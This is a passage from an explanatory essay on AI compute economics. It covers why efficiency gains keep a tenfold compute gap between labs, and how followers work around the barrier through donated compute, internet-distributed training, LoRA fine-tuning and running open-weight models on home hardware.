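### A tenfold gap stays tenfold

Cheaper training doesn't by itself close a gap in compute, because the richer developer can use the same methods. Suppose a lab can afford 100 units of compute and a follower can afford 10, and both adopt a technique with a 3x multiplier:

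| | Lab | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| After one 3x technique | 300 | 30 | 10 to 1 |
| After two | 900 | 90 | 10 to 1 |
| After three | 2,700 | 270 | 10 to 1 |

The follower nearly reaches the lab's original level after two techniques and is well past it after three, but the lab is still ten times ahead.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) name these two outcomes in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of ability, and the performance effect is that everyone gets a better model for the same money. They argue that the developers who spend most on compute will therefore usually be the first to reach new abilities, including dangerous ones, and that others will follow as costs fall. On this view, the lag is useful because it gives governments and companies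 time to prepare before an ability becomes widely available.

A lab's compute lead over a follower can become less useful even if the ratio between them stays the same. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 69%. If a follower at 50% and a lab at 69% both adopt six techniques that each triple efficiency, their scores rise to 91% and 95%. The follower has then caught up on any task that a 91% model does well enough, though the tenfold gap may matter as much as ever on harder tasks.

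The example also assumes that both sides can use every technique equally well and that the ratio between their budgets stays the same. A technique that saves more at larger scale would widen the gap. The gap could narrow if a rich lab spent more of its money on customers and less on training.

### Ways round the barrier

#### Donated compute

Companies have supplied computing power for other people's training since Google lent its chips to students copying GPT-2, but the amounts are small compared with what current models use. OpenAI offered $1 million in computing credits for a contest in March and April 2026, according to the contest's page on Mintlify. Contestants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a model that would fit in 16 megabytes. At $3 per chip-hour, $1 million would pay for 250,000 such runs, or for about a twelfth of Kimi K2.5's training compute if the chips ran at 40% of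 their top speed.

That makes donations much better suited to finding techniques than to training large models. The Yale students used GPUs that their course provided, and the idea behind their speedrun record had already done well in OpenAI's contest.

#### Training over the internet

Developers can also pool chips in different places. Normally, machines that train a model together have to exchange their proposed changes after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, those changes take up 20 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and sending them takes nearly three minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, lets each site train alone for many steps before the sites average their changes.

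Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines across three continents, finishing in November 2024. The sites compressed their changes and exchanged them only once every 100 steps. Training on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of GPT-3's total and about 1% of Kimi K2.5's. In March 2026 another group described Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1's and one and a half times as much as GPT-3's.

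Pooling has therefore reached the scale of GPT-3 about six years after OpenAI did, but most of the computing was done on data-centre servers, not home computers. The chips no longer have to be in one building, but someone still has to own or rent them. Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster of 512 H200s for INTELLECT-3 in November 2025, and started from an open-weight model by Z.ai instead of training from scratch.

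#### Fine-tuning

The cheapest way to get a good model is to start with someone else's and fine-tune it, which means training the finished model a little further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 20 minutes on one H100 at 40% of its top speed.

Memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic, because training normally needs about 16 bytes per parameter. LoRA, a popular method, freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to each matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an addition of rank 16 has 2 × 4,096 × 16 parameters, which is 0.8% of the original 16.8 million. If the frozen parameters are also stored as 4-bit numbers, a model with tens of billions of parameters can fit on one chip during training.

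Fine-tuning the 801 model took little of the compute, since the team used 6 billion tokens, about a two-thousandth of the number used in pretraining. The model then had the highest average on four agent tests, ahead of similar-sized models that had been through complete post-training. But its pretraining data had already included 134 billion tokens of agent-style data, and fine-tuning couldn't have made up for a weak base model. An individual who fine-tunes a model therefore depends on a company or research group to pay for pretraining and release the base model for free.

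#### Running models at home

Running a strong model is much easier than training one. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that run on a single gaming graphics card were about nine months behind the frontier on average, and within a year on most of the tests it used. A suitable card had 32 GB of memory and cost about $2,500. Epoch AI cautioned that small models are more likely to be tuned for benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

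By November 2026 Willison was writing about running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. Stored as 4-bit numbers, its 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 GB. The laptop's owner benefits from every efficiency technique Alibaba used, without knowing any of them or paying for the training. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is still far too big for a laptop. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 1.5 terabytes, as much memory as 47 of those graphics cards have.
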